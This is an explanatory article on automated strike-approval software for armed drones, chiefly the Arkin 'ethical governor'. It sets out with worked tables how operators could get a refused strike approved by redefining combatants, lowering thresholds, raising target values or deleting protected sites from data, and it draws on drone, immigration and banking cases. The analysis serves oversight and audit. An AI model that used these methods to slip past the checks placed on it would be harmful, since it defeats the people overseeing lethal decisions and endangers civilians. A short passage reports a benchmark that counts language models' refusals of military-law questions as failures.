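# How operators can defeat automated strike checks by changing definitions, limits and inputs

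## What an automated strike check does and what it takes on trust

An automated strike check is software that tests a proposed attack against a set of rules and can reject the attack or withhold approval if it breaks a rule. It might reject an attack because the evidence identifying the target is too weak, or because too many civilians would probably die. Engineers have designed such software since the 2000s, mostly for armed drones and mostly in anticipation of weapons that select their own targets.

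A force that attacks after the check refuses has openly overridden it. In circumvention, the check stays switched on, but someone changes its definitions, its limits, the scope of its rules or the information it receives, so that the software approves the same attack it would have refused. Public evidence of circumvention comes mostly from human review procedures and from software that recommends targets, in US drone and air campaigns and in Israel's war in Gaza. Whether that evidence applies to an automated veto depends on what the veto computes itself and what it receives already decided.

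### The law behind the rules

The rules start from the law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law. Its first principle, distinction, allows an attacker to target enemy fighters and military objects but not civilians or civilian property. *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, an Australian Army research paper by Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, stresses the often overlooked point that distinction is first of all a permission to kill enemy combatants, with the ban on targeting everyone else as its counterpart. The definition of "combatant" therefore largely determines whom an attacker may target.

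Strictly, a combatant is a member of the armed forces of a state at war with another state. Members of armed groups that fight a state generally lack that status, but the law still lets an attacker target many of them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would limit lawful targets in these groups to people whose continuing job is to fight, while the United States accepts a wider test of membership. Here, "combatant" means anyone an attacker may lawfully target because they belong to a fighting force. Fighters who surrender, or whose wounds put them out of action, regain protection from attack.

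Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. On the ICRC's reading, an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to cause military harm or hurt protected people, causes that harm directly, and serves one side against the other. Planting a roadside bomb qualifies, but selling food to fighters does not. The ICRC treats technology companies and their employees as civilian by default, but their protection can lapse if staff carry out certain activities in support of military operations. The rule is hard for a machine to apply because it depends on what a person is doing at a given moment and why.

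Proportionality applies once the target is lawful. It forbids an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage the attacker expects. The law gives no formula for weighing the two. To inform the judgment, staff prepare a collateral damage estimate, which forecasts the harm to civilians and civilian property. Some engineers define proportionality differently. In *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues describe it as avoiding excessive force for the objective. That definition is a weaker safeguard, because even the smallest bomb that achieves the objective can kill far too many civilians.

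Rules of engagement are a force's own orders on when, where and against whom it may fire. They must stay within the law but are often much stricter, so a commander can forbid for one mission something the law allows.

### The ethical governor

*An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (Arkin, Ulam and Duncan, 2009) describes the best documented design for a check that can refuse a strike. The three researchers built the governor at the Georgia Institute of Technology with funding from the US Army Research Office, and ran it only in a simulator. It sits between the control software, which proposes an action, and the hardware that carries it out. When a proposed lethal action fails a test, the governor replaces it with a harmless one. In the prototype, the drone resumes its mission and the planning software receives the rule that caused the refusal, so that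 it or a human commander can try something else.

For each object in view, the drone's perception system outputs a class $p$, such as combatant or noncombatant, and a certainty $\lambda$ that the class is right. Operators set a threshold $\tau$ for each class before the mission. If the threshold for combatants were 0.90, for example, a target labeled "combatant" with certainty 0.92 would go forward and one with certainty 0.85 would not.

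Each rule is a record with a type (prohibition or obligation), a legal origin, a plain-English description, a switch that makes it active or inactive, and a logical formula. The formula for protecting cultural sites is "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark". If both parts are true, the prohibition applies and the drone may not fire.

Arkin and colleagues divide the rules between two stores. Long-term memory holds the prohibitions derived from the laws of war. These persist across missions, and changing them requires special "two-key" permission. Short-term memory holds the rules of engagement for the current mission, which may forbid or require an attack. The published design has no comparable safeguard for short-term memory.

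The tests run in a fixed order:

1. Lethal force has authorisation, military necessity exists, and a person has assumed responsibility. A companion prototype, which Arkin, Wagner and Duncan (2009), in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems*, describe, advises the operator on that responsibility before the mission.
2. The certainty of the target's class reaches the threshold. If it falls short, the drone may manoeuvre for a better look.
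3. Every active prohibition is false. A single true one ends the matter.
4. At least one active obligation is true, meaning that the orders require this kind of target to be attacked.
5. Some combination of weapon and release point keeps the damage within the limit for this target.

Write $F$ for the active prohibitions, $O$ for the active obligations, $D(w,x)$ for the predicted damage from weapon $w$ released at point $x$, and $L(n)$ for the damage allowed at military necessity $n$. After authorisation, the governor lets the drone fire only if

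$$\lambda \ge \tau, \quad \text{some } o \in O \text{ is true}, \quad \text{and some } (w,x) \text{ exists with no } f \in F \text{ true and } D(w,x) \le L(n).$$

The fourth test makes the governor stricter than the law. The law allows a soldier to attack a lawful target or let it go, but the governor permits an attack only where an order requires one, so its default is to do nothing.

The fifth test searches for an acceptable attack. The program starts with the weapon most likely to destroy the target and checks every release point from which that weapon would work. It discards any point that breaks a prohibition, predicts the damage at the others and keeps the lowest figure. If that figure is too high, the program repeats the search with a less effective weapon, and if no weapon passes, it rejects the strike. The search finds the least harmful release point for the most effective weapon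 that passes, but a smaller weapon further down the list might have spared more people.

The damage figure takes in wrecked structures and casualties among civilians, enemy fighters and friendly troops. The published algorithm leaves open how to weigh these against each other. Legal proportionality, by contrast, sets only the civilian harm against the advantage. The limit comes from a table, with values that Arkin and colleagues invented for the demonstration:

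| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | allowed | refused | refused | refused |
| 2 | allowed | allowed | refused | refused |
| 3 | allowed | allowed | allowed | refused |
| 4 | allowed | allowed | allowed | refused |
| 5 (highest) | allowed | allowed | allowed | allowed |

In the bottom row, which covers targets of the highest importance, the governor cannot refuse a strike as disproportionate, no matter how many civilians it would kill. The prohibitions still hold, so a hospital remains off limits. The legal test of proportionality applies to every target, whatever its importance.

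### A funeral and a convoy

Arkin and colleagues demonstrated the governor in two simulated missions. A drone with four Hellfire missiles and two GBU-12 bombs flies a set route with orders to attack groups of soldiers, small convoys and tanks, but only inside two "kill zones". The targets are of low importance (level 2 in the table). For the demonstration, the control software proposes to attack every enemy it identifies, so any restraint comes from the governor.

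In the first mission, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery. The target's classification is certain enough, and the group is inside a kill zone. But the governor suppresses the attack at the third test because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, where attacks are prohibited. It does this before it estimates how many mourners might die.

In the second, harder mission, an enemy convoy stands in the other kill zone, with a hospital close by to the west, a crowded apartment building to the north and a parked taxi to the south. No prohibition rules out an attack outright, and an order to engage enemy convoys creates the obligation to attack. The search then starts with the GBU-12, which has a 90 per cent chance of success against a small convoy in the made-up weapon data, compared with 20 per cent for a Hellfire and 2 per cent for the drone's gun.

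The data also give the bomb a 500-foot circle for structural damage and a 2,000-foot circle for noncombatant casualties. The governor rejects release points whose 500-foot circle touches the hospital or the apartments, then uses predicted casualties to choose among the rest. It finds a point that leaves both buildings undamaged and approves the strike, though the people in the taxi may die. The table allows low collateral damage at level 2, and no release point would have reduced the expected casualties to zero.

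The two missions show that the logic runs as its designers intended, but not how often it would be right. The researchers built both scenes by hand, so the people identified as soldiers were soldiers and the hospital was on the map.

### What the governor has to accept

Outside a simulator, someone has to supply the facts the governor relies on. The governor cannot test whether a person is a combatant. It receives a label and a number and compares the number with the threshold. It also accepts the boundaries of protected sites, the estimate of who is nearby, the blast data and the importance of the target as given. Operators depend on these settings and could also change several of them.

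Arkin and colleagues acknowledged the largest gap, calling it "a major assumption of this research" that machines could identify targets accurately, and attach a sound measure of uncertainty, in the confusion of battle. They believed this would ultimately be possible. Their design also let outside intelligence update a target's label, by methods they had yet to work out.

The assumption is weakest where fighters wear no uniform. The ICRC's *Constant care must be taken to address bias in military AI* (2025) gives the example of a system whose designers treat prepaid phone cards as a sign of the enemy in a place where many migrant workers use them. Another system might learn to classify groups of armed men as targets where people carry rifles to hunt or to celebrate. Such a system could apply the wrong label with high certainty, and the threshold would then offer no protection. A certainty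 of 0.92 means eight mistakes in a hundred only if someone has measured the error rate in the conditions where the force is fighting.

The governor also judges each attack by itself, so ten strikes that each put one taxi at risk would all pass. *Mechanical Conscience* (2026), which proposes a successor, criticizes the whole family of designs that followed the governor for assessing single actions or short plans and not tracking how far a system has drifted over time.

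Research on the idea has continued, but only in the laboratory. Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, working with Lockheed Martin under a contract from the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, later proposed scoring an autonomous weapon's readiness before anyone deploys it. A score of 0 would mean that the proposed use is illegal, and a score of 1 that it meets the legal minimum, as a military lawyer defines it. They too would test weapons in simulation, and they illustrate the method with the convoy, the hospital and the taxi.

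### Refusing, recommending and following a number

Discussions of military AI often confuse a machine veto with software that recommends targets or with numerical rules that staff apply. The practical difference is that, with a machine veto, the weapon does not fire without the governor's approval.

A target-recommending system has no such control over the weapon. The ICRC describes the wider category, decision-support systems, as software that processes large amounts of data to assist military decisions. One example is Lavender, which Defence Connect's *AI on the battlefield* describes as a tool the Israeli military used to identify suspected Hamas operatives.

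Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* illustrates such a system with a fictional case based on real technologies. Software scores each resident from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to belong to the enemy army, and counts anyone who scores seven or more as a member. A man called Christo scores seven. An analyst has three minutes to review his social media posts, contacts and movements, skips some of the evidence and confirms the rating. If Christo had scored six, the software would not have proposed him as a target, but it would not have stopped the army from attacking him on other grounds.

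People can enforce even a very strict numerical rule without software. David Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, told Air & Space Forces Magazine, in *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, that during the 2015 air campaign against Islamic State in Syria, planners could not attack some targets without complete certainty of zero collateral damage, and approval could take more than 45 days. The people enforcing that rule could refer a case upwards, ask for an exception or notice when an estimate made no sense.

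Evidence about one of the three bears on the others because they can be combined. The governor could use a recommending system's score as $\lambda$, that system's cut-off as $\tau$, and a commander's limit on civilian deaths as $L(n)$. A veto built this way would inherit any error or change in those numbers. This is an inference from the design, since nobody has published a record of a fielded veto using such inputs.

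### Fielded systems in late 2026

As of December 2026, no armed force has publicly described a system in service that refuses attacks because the target is probably a civilian or because too many civilians would die. Several existing tools come close in some respects.

The oldest example is a US Army and Marine Corps artillery program, described in *Joint Targeting with the Advanced Field Artillery Tactical Data System (AFATDS)* (Hughes, 1995), that compares each fire mission with the restrictions in force. If a missile's path would cross an air corridor, the operator receives an amber warning, and the request goes to an officer who approves or denies it. The software can delay the mission, but the officer decides whether to refuse it. The restriction in Hughes's example keeps missiles away from aircraft.

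The nearest equivalent for civilians is the Collateral Concern Check Framework from Palantir, a data company that supplies targeting software to the Pentagon. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the framework requires operators to search the area around a proposed target for places such as schools, hospitals and housing. The search always includes the No Strike List, a worldwide register of protected civilian facilities, but users choose the radius and any other data. Palantir's engineers told the magazine that the decision is left to a human. *Target Workbench* (2023), the company's description of the related planning tool, lists warnings and configurable approvals but no way for the software to refuse a strike.

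Some fielded equipment does withhold fire. The Smash rifle sight locks onto a target and, as a British soldier told Janes, releases the trigger only when an optimum shot is possible. Britain has ordered 500, and Army Recognition's *U.S. Orders More SMASH 2000LE Fire Control Systems* (2026) reports a new US award worth $10.7 million for defence against small drones. The sight tests whether the bullet will hit but does not check whether the target is lawful.

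The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, requires an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon to break off an engagement or ask the operator if it cannot complete the engagement within its limits of time, area and other constraints. The standard is what the commander and operator intended, so a weapon could satisfy the rule and still carry out an unlawful order within those limits.

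Newer proposals similarly divide the work between software and people. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "legal interlock" that would block any engagement outside the mission plan, but leaves distinction and proportionality to the commander and a legal officer. *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, from the US research organisation CNA, suggests software that would alert a crew when new people appear near a target or when the scene no longer matches the collateral damage estimate. The crew would still decide whether to stop.

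General-purpose language models sometimes refuse military requests, but these refusals are not a strike check, because they do not stop a weapon from being used. *ARMOR 2025* (2026), a test of such models on military law and rules of engagement, found few refusals. Qwen 3 Next 80B declined nine questions, or 1.7 per cent. Refusals tended to cluster in high-stakes subjects, such as whom a force may engage. The benchmark counts them as failures because they leave the user without advice.

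Classified systems may go further than any of these, but outsiders have little evidence about them. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, says that Maven, the Pentagon's main AI targeting system, supported almost all of the 13,500 US strikes in Iran in 2026. It found no clear public requirement for Maven to slow down after grave civilian harm. It can even be impossible to establish whether AI was used in a particular attack. In The Independent's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*, US Central Command said it had "no way of knowing" whether AI had helped to select the target of the strike that killed a student named Abdul-Rahman. It also said it had found no errors in the collateral damage estimate.

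## How a check can be defeated without being overridden

A check's result depends on both the strike and values that people have chosen or supplied, so changing those values can change the result even when the strike stays the same. A simplified version of the governor's tests shows where this can happen.

As before, $\tau$ is the acceptance threshold and $F$ the set of active prohibitions. Let $p$ now be the class of people or objects that the rules allow a force to attack, and $\lambda_p$ the certainty that the target belongs to it. $D$ is the expected number of civilian deaths and $L(n)$ the number allowed for a target of assigned value $n$. The check approves a strike only if

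$$\lambda_p \ge \tau, \quad D \le L(n), \quad \text{and no } f \in F \text{ is true}.$$

The model omits the governor's requirement for an order to attack and its search for a suitable weapon, and it counts only civilian deaths.

Circumvention changes one or more of these values so that a refused strike passes, with the same people, place and weapon. The formula offers five ways to do this:

- redefine the class $p$, so that it takes in the target or some of the people nearby;
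- lower the threshold $\tau$;
- raise the limit $L$, or the value $n$ assigned to the target;
- remove a rule from $F$, or narrow its scope;
- alter the information from which the software works out $\lambda_p$, $D$ and whether a prohibition applies.

Someone could also rewrite the program itself. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) describe a small robot that helped a person win a guessing game. When they changed one line of its code, the robot began to compete with the person or to point out the losing choice. They concluded that preventing misuse takes governance backed by law, because engineering alone cannot do it. The five changes listed above are easier to make than a code change, since operators need to adjust most of these values in normal use.

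A hypothetical strike shows how the changes differ. The target is a suspected commander in a house. No prohibition applies, and the software's confidence in the identification is 0.93, above the threshold of 0.90. But it estimates that the strike would kill eight civilians, and the limit is five.

| Change | Certainty and threshold | Deaths and limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.93, needs 0.90 | 8, limit 5 | refused |
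| Count four of the eight civilians as combatants | 0.93, needs 0.90 | 4, limit 5 | approved |
| Lower the threshold | 0.93, needs 0.80 | 8, limit 5 | refused |
| Assign the target a higher value | 0.93, needs 0.90 | 8, limit 10 | approved |
| Switch off the rule protecting religious sites | 0.93, needs 0.90 | 8, limit 5 | refused |
| Use an occupancy figure half the size | 0.93, needs 0.90 | 4, limit 5 | approved |

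If the original estimate was right, the same eight people die in all three approved versions. A lower threshold would not get this strike approved, because it failed on civilian deaths and no religious site was involved. Redefining the class is more versatile than either, since one definition can decide both whom the force may attack and which bystanders count as civilians. False information can affect all three tests.

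### The five changes applied to the governor

There is no report of anyone manipulating the ethical governor. The following examples are inferences from its published design, and they use invented numbers where the design gives none.

Suppose the drone's perception system gives a confidence of 0.55 that a man near the convoy is an enemy soldier and 0.97 that he is a military-age male. If the permitted class is "enemy soldier" and the threshold is 0.90, the governor blocks the strike. If operators redefine the class as any military-age male inside the kill zone, the governor compares 0.97 with the threshold and allows the strike, even though the evidence about the man has not changed.

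The new definition also changes the damage estimate. The GBU-12's 2,000-foot circle applies only to noncombatants, and the radius for combatants is 1,000 feet. A man standing 1,500 feet from the impact therefore counts as a possible casualty only if he is classed as a noncombatant. Within 1,000 feet he counts either way, because the governor's total includes enemy casualties, so relabelling him as a combatant lowers the total only if the software gives combatants less weight than civilians. A check that counted only civilian deaths would exclude him at any distance once he was relabelled.

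Lowering the certainty threshold from 0.90 to 0.80 would let through a target with a certainty of 0.85. If the certainties are accurate, 15 of every 100 people the software labels combatants at 0.85 are not combatants, and the lower threshold exposes them to attack. The drone may manoeuvre for a better look only while a target is below the threshold, so lowering it also removes that precaution for these targets.

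A simpler change is to raise a target's military necessity. Under the governor's proportionality table, an increase from 2 to 3 makes medium collateral damage acceptable, and an increase to 5 makes high damage acceptable. In the convoy mission, the apartments were safe only because a level 2 target did not justify damaging them. At level 5, the governor could accept a bomb that wrecked them. The hospital would stay off limits because a separate prohibition protects it.

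A higher necessity level can also lead to a larger weapon. Suppose the bomb would cause medium damage even from its best release point. At level 2 the governor would reject the bomb and try a Hellfire missile, which in the prototype's data endangers noncombatants within 20 feet, compared with 2,000 feet for the bomb. At level 3 it would accept the bomb and stop searching. The higher level would then put more civilians at risk, even though the governor might have approved the missile at level 2.

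Some rules are harder to change than others. The prohibition that stopped the attack on the funeral has two-key protection. The published design gives no such protection to the rule against attacking outside the kill zones, which belongs to the mission's rules of engagement. If a convoy stops half a mile beyond the boundary, the governor blocks an attack on it, but someone could redraw the zone to include it. The design also states no two-key requirement for certainty thresholds.

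Deleting the cemetery from the landmark data gets around the two-key protection. The rule stays active and unchanged, but the software no longer generates the statement that the target is near a cultural landmark, so the prohibition never applies. The governor could still block the strike because of the damage estimate. The software recomputes its evidence each time it evaluates an action, so a better camera view might correct a mistaken label, but the cemetery would stay missing until someone restored it to the data.

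### The traces left by an override and by a changed setting

Arkin and colleagues designed the override to be hard to use and easy to notice. Two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, must authorise it separately. The operator sees each prohibition the strike would violate, with an explanation, and has to tick it off. The system logs the event and notifies legal counsel and higher authorities, including international ones. Even after the override, it keeps warning the operator about violations.

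The final decision depends on a variable called permission-to-fire, and an override reverses the governor's decision. If the governor refuses and the operator overrides it, the weapon can fire. It can also fire without an override if someone has changed a setting so that the governor approves. The log shows a refusal and an override in the first case but an ordinary approval in the second, and an ordinary approval does not trigger a notice to the lawyers.

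A changed setting leaves some trace. Before a mission, the operator must read and accept every obligation to attack, review any prohibition that has changed since their training, and type their name to accept responsibility. Changes to the permanent rules require written acknowledgement. Arkin and colleagues also wanted the software to report other changes to its configuration, but the prototype's review covers only obligations and prohibitions, not certainty thresholds, necessity levels, landmark maps or weapon data. The operator who does the review may also be the person who wanted the change, and the review does not list the strikes that the old settings would have stopped.

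The field in the rule records that turns a rule on or off is used both to configure a mission and to mark an operator's override, so a log of that field alone would not show which had happened.

These differences make it easier to change a setting than to override the check when someone wants a refused strike to go ahead. Arkin and colleagues suggest that it might be wise to leave out the override, so that the system could err only by holding fire. That would work only if users could not change the settings either, because doing so would otherwise be the main way around a refusal.

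Matthias (2011), in *Algorithmic moral control of war robots*, raises a related objection to the governor's name, which comes from the device that regulates a steam engine's speed. He argues that the designer or operator of an armed robot has a conflict of interest that a steam engine's owner does not, and that this makes effective control impossible in the proposed design. The owner has every reason to want the engine to run at a safe speed, whereas a commander may want the attack that the governor forbids. The conflict is real, but it does not make every possible check ineffective. It would matter less if the people who wanted the strike could not change the settings.

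US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has changed the settings of an automated tool partly to reduce overrides. The tool scores the people ICE arrests and recommends whether to detain or release them. Supervisors make the decision and must justify any disagreement with the tool in writing. For *Manipulating Risk* (2020), Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring rules after four years of requests and litigation. They found that in January 2014 ICE lowered the minimum score for a "medium" danger to the public from 5 to 4 and for a "high" danger from 12 to 9, and raised the score for most recent drug possession convictions from 2 to 4.

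For someone whose only record was one such conviction, neither change alone would have mattered, because four points was still low on the old scale and two points was low on the new one. Together, the changes moved the person into the medium category and ruled out a recommendation of release. Some other changes favoured release, including lower scores for petty larceny and more credit for family ties. Evans and Koulish asked for the evidence behind the changes and received nothing that explained the scoring.

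The ICE tool only makes recommendations and cannot veto a decision, but its history matters for anyone who audits a strike check by counting overrides. Overrides could fall because the check has become more accurate or because someone has adjusted it until its results match its users' decisions.

### Error, recalibration and deception

The formula alone cannot identify circumvention, because an innocent change can have the same effect. For example, a hospital might be missing from the governor's map, and the governor might approve a strike beside it. The omission is an honest error if a clerk mistyped the coordinates, a proper correction if staff removed the hospital after confirming that it had closed for good, and deception if an enemy deleted the entry to provoke an atrocity. It is circumvention if a planner deleted the entry for a working hospital because the governor had blocked the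 strike.

Lowering a threshold can be equally innocent. Suppose a force chose a threshold of 0.90 because it would accept no more than ten mistaken identifications in a hundred. Field tests then show that only five in a hundred targets with a score of 0.85 are misidentified, because the software's scores understate its accuracy. The force could lower the threshold to 0.85 and stay within its original standard, but making the same change without those tests would relax the standard.

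Four questions help separate these cases: who had authority to make the change, whether new evidence prompted it, whether anyone recorded it, and whether it was meant to get a particular strike approved.

US rules of engagement are fairly clear about who may loosen restrictions and who may only tighten them. *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a US Army handbook for military lawyers, explains that measures reserved for the president, the defence secretary or the most senior regional commanders generally permit something otherwise restricted, while measures delegated to lower commanders only restrict. The standing rules, which the Department of Defense (2023) released in part, let commanders at every level tighten rules that the defence secretary has approved, provided they report it. Applied to an automated check, the same principle would let a junior commander raise a threshold from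 0.90 to 0.95 but not lower it to 0.80. This is an analogy, since the rules date from 2005 and concern orders to troops.

The evidence for a change should be about the thing being changed. A new count of a building's residents can justify a new casualty estimate, but the importance of the person inside cannot. The record should show the old value, the new value, the reason for the change, and any refused strikes it would affect. The purpose of a change is the hardest thing to establish, because people rarely write down that they changed a setting to get around a refusal. Its timing can help reveal the purpose, as can asking whether they would have made the change if the check had already approved the strike.

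A banking scandal shows how the questions work together. In January 2012 a unit of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its limit for value at risk, an estimate of how much a portfolio could lose. According to the U.S. Senate's *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), the unit hurriedly adopted a new model while still over the limit. The new model cut measured risk by 50 per cent and ended the breach, although the traders were adding to their positions. In May the bank found calculation errors, withdrew the model and restored the old one. By the end of the year the portfolio had lost at least $6.2 billion.

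The unit had some evidence for the change, since its analysts had concluded that the old model overstated risk. People inside the bank knew about the change, and senior managers knew about the breach. But the bank had not obtained the required approval from its regulator, and the timing suggests that the purpose was to end the breach. The investigators found that the bank mostly handled its other breaches by ignoring them or raising the limit. A record of the change and a plausible technical argument were not enough to justify it.

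### Two hard cases

In the first invented case, testers finish a study in March showing that a force's software underestimates its certainty, and they recommend lowering the threshold from 0.90 to 0.85. Nobody acts on the study. In April the check blocks a strike on a rocket team because the certainty is 0.87. The commander responsible for thresholds remembers the study, lowers the threshold for the whole force that evening and records the reason. The strike then passes the check.

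The commander had authority, evidence and a proper record, but the refusal prompted the change. On balance this is recalibration, because the study came first and supported the same change for every target. The judgment would be different if the commander restored the old threshold the next morning, which would suggest the change was for one strike, or if the study covered only desert terrain and the rocket team was in a city. An independent reviewer could check both points before the force acted on the new approval.

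In the other case, an officer is allowed to assign values to targets. Of 200 targets at level 2, the check has refused 40 because the strikes would cause medium damage. The officer re-examines 30 of those 40, finds new and accurate intelligence about each one, raises all 30 to level 3 and records every step. The check then approves all 30.

Each change looks sound by itself, so an auditor who examined one file at a time would miss the problem with how the officer selected targets. If the officer had chosen 30 of the 200 targets at random, only about six would have been among those the check had refused. The officer also never looked for intelligence that might lower the value of an approved target. Some of the upgrades may be correct, but the procedure is circumvention because the officer looked only for reasons to reverse refusals.

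### When a commander orders the change

A commander might object that a change ordered from the top is policy and does not circumvent the check. *Rules of Engagement* defines a force's rules as directives from "competent military authority". On this view, if that authority wants a different threshold or limit, the check should apply the new one.

The objection is right about many changes. A government that has set stricter rules than the law requires, to avoid escalation or to influence world opinion, can lawfully relax them later. US rules also let an authorised official change a force's class by declaring it hostile. US troops may then attack its members because they belong to it, without waiting for a hostile act. A check that adopted the new class would be implementing a lawful order as long as the people in that class were lawful targets.

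Having the authority to change a general rule does not make every change general policy. Suppose a commander raises the limit on civilian deaths from five to ten at noon, gets one previously refused strike approved and restores the old limit at one o'clock. The commander may have had the power to order the strike openly, but then the log should record an override. Changing the limit for an hour leads to the same attack, but the log records an ordinary approval. A lasting change that covers many targets, such as Israel's order of October 2023 on civilian deaths, has a stronger claim to being general policy.

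Even a lasting, openly acknowledged policy can leave a check offering little protection. In 2017 ICE changed its detention tool so that it never recommended release. The Department of Homeland Security said it did this to align the tool with a presidential order (Defense One, 2018). The change was general and came from the responsible department, so it counts as policy by the tests above. But a recommendation to refuse release no longer showed that the tool had rated someone too risky to release, because it would not have recommended release for anyone.

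*Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions* (Hausman, 2025) used the suddenness of the change to measure its effect. Releases fell from around 10 per cent of decisions to around 5 per cent. Officers could still depart from the recommendation, but supervisors became more likely to overrule them when they ordered a release. If changing a recommendation can do this, changing the output of a veto could plausibly have at least as large an effect, though a person would still have to propose each strike.

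Senior commanders must also obey the law, and their subordinates may dispute whether they have done so. In January 2009 NATO's top commander, General John Craddock, told his forces that they could directly attack Afghan drug producers and facilities. According to a Der Spiegel article reprinted in the ICRC's *Afghanistan, Drug Dealers as Legitimate Targets*, he wrote that troops no longer needed evidence that each trafficker or facility was a military objective. Craddock relied on a meeting of NATO defence ministers the previous October, and argued that the drug trade was inseparable from the insurgency.

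The two generals who received the text, Egon Ramms and David McKiernan, refused to follow it. They thought it broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, and McKiernan's office objected that it would create a "new category" of target. NATO's spokesman, quoted in Dawn, would not confirm the contents and called the text "not an order but guidance".

In the model's terms, Craddock's text changed the permitted class from traffickers with a proven link to the insurgency to traffickers in general. Suppose intelligence gave a 0.95 probability that a man traded opium and a 0.40 probability that he belonged to the insurgency. With a threshold of 0.90, an automated check would refuse the strike under the old class and approve it under the new one. No such check was involved in 2009. Two generals objected after comparing the new category with the law, a comparison the governor could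 not have made.

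## Counting people as combatants

The best-known example of a broad definition of "combatant" comes from the US drone campaign under President Barack Obama, where officials used it to classify people whom strikes had already killed.

### The reported rule on military-age males

In the New York Times article *Secret 'Kill List' Proves a Test of Obama's Principles and Will*, Becker and Shane (2012) reported that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. They attributed this to several unnamed administration officials.

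A military-age male is a man or older boy who looks old enough to fight. The term is not a legal category, and the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, notes that military doctrine does not define it either. The council says soldiers in unsecured parts of Afghanistan could require a biometric scan from any "fighting-age" male, meaning those aged 15 to 70.

The counting method mattered because Obama had set a limit on CIA strikes that depended on the risk to civilians. Days after he took office in 2009, he learned that a strike had killed innocent Pakistanis. Aides said he then tightened the rules and wanted to make the decision himself whenever the CIA lacked "near certainty" that a strike would kill no civilians. Becker and Shane wrote that the tighter rules did not change the programme much, partly because of how officials counted the dead.

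They did not report that anyone used the counting rule to forecast deaths before a strike. But using it to count deaths afterwards can still weaken a limit set beforehand, because an agency whose records show hardly any civilian deaths will find it easier to be nearly certain that its next strike will cause none.

Officials defended the method as simple logic. They said people in an area of known terrorist activity, or in the company of a senior al-Qaeda figure, were "probably up to no good". One official argued that al-Qaeda was too insular and paranoid to give innocent neighbours a lift to the border in a truck full of guns and bombs. That argument is reasonable for the truck, but mostly because of the weapons and the route. A man's presence near a target is much weaker evidence in a village or an apartment block, where fighters have relatives and neighbours.

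Some people inside the government doubted the resulting counts. John Brennan, Obama's counterterrorism adviser, had said in 2011 that a year of strikes had not killed a single noncombatant, and a senior official later put civilian deaths in Pakistan under Obama in the "single digits". Three former senior intelligence officials told Becker and Shane they did not believe the number could be so low. Another official objected that those doing the counting reasoned "there were seven guys, so they must all be militants" when they were not really sure who the dead were.

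### The official figures for 2009 to 2015

In July 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) published the administration's own numbers in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). In a footnote, the ODNI denied that officials deemed all military-age males near a target to be combatants. It also said that it counted people as non-combatants when there was too little evidence to call them combatants. Becker and Shane had described the opposite default.

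Both accounts could be true. They are four years apart, and ODNI said its review methods had evolved. A denial that officials counted *all* such men as combatants also leaves open how many they did count.

The figures cover 473 strikes between January 2009 and December 2015, and exclude Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria:

| Deaths | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Combatants, US government | 2,372 to 2,581 |
| Non-combatants, US government | 64 to 116 |
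| Non-combatants, non-governmental organisations | more than 200 to slightly more than 900 |

Non-combatants made up 2 to 5 per cent of the dead, according to the government's figures. Their share was roughly a third if the government's total was about right but the highest outside estimate of non-combatants was correct.

ODNI attributed the gap to intelligence that outside groups could not see, and to false claims that terrorist organisations had planted in local media. Either could explain part of it. But ODNI published only totals, so outsiders could not tell which deaths the two sides had classified differently.

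ODNI's definition of "non-combatant" also left room for disagreement. It excluded members of enemy forces, people taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone else "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". Under that wording, if the government decides it may target someone, that person's death does not count as a civilian death.

### One house under two rules

Nobody has reported a machine veto that contains the military-age male rule, but an invented example shows how one would work. A house holds one confirmed target, six other men, two women and three children. A strike would kill all twelve, and the limit is five expected civilian deaths. The software has no data on the six men except their sex and approximate age.

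| Treatment of the six other men | Combatants counted | Civilians counted | Result with a limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Civilians unless evidence shows otherwise | 1 | 11 | refused |
| Combatants unless evidence clears them | 7 | 5 | approved |

The second rule lowers the expected civilian deaths from 11 to 5, although the same twelve people would die.

Now suppose the confirmed target, the only known fighter in the house, leaves before the strike. If the check counts unknown men as civilians, it finds nobody in the house whom the force may attack and rejects the strike, whatever the limit. If it counts them as combatants, it finds six targets and five civilians and approves the strike.

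The new label can also make the attack look more valuable. An officer weighing one fighter against 11 civilians would see seven fighters against five. In a check like the ethical governor, the officer might assign a higher level of military necessity to a group of seven than to a single man, which would also raise the limit.

The officials' argument about probability does not justify this treatment, even if they were right about the odds. Suppose each of the six men has a 70 per cent chance of being a fighter. The expected number of civilian deaths is then

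$$D = 5 + 6 \times 0.3 = 6.8,$$

which is over the limit. The rule reaches five only by rounding each man's 30 per cent chance of being a civilian down to zero. If intelligence confirmed that five of the six were fighters and the last was a civilian, the count would be six and the check should still refuse.

Counting unknown men as combatants also removes a reason to gather more intelligence. If they counted as civilians, poor intelligence would make the strike harder to approve, so the people who want it would have a reason to keep watching the house. Under this rule, poor intelligence makes approval easier, and further surveillance could only hurt the case for the strike, because it might show that one of the men is a civilian.

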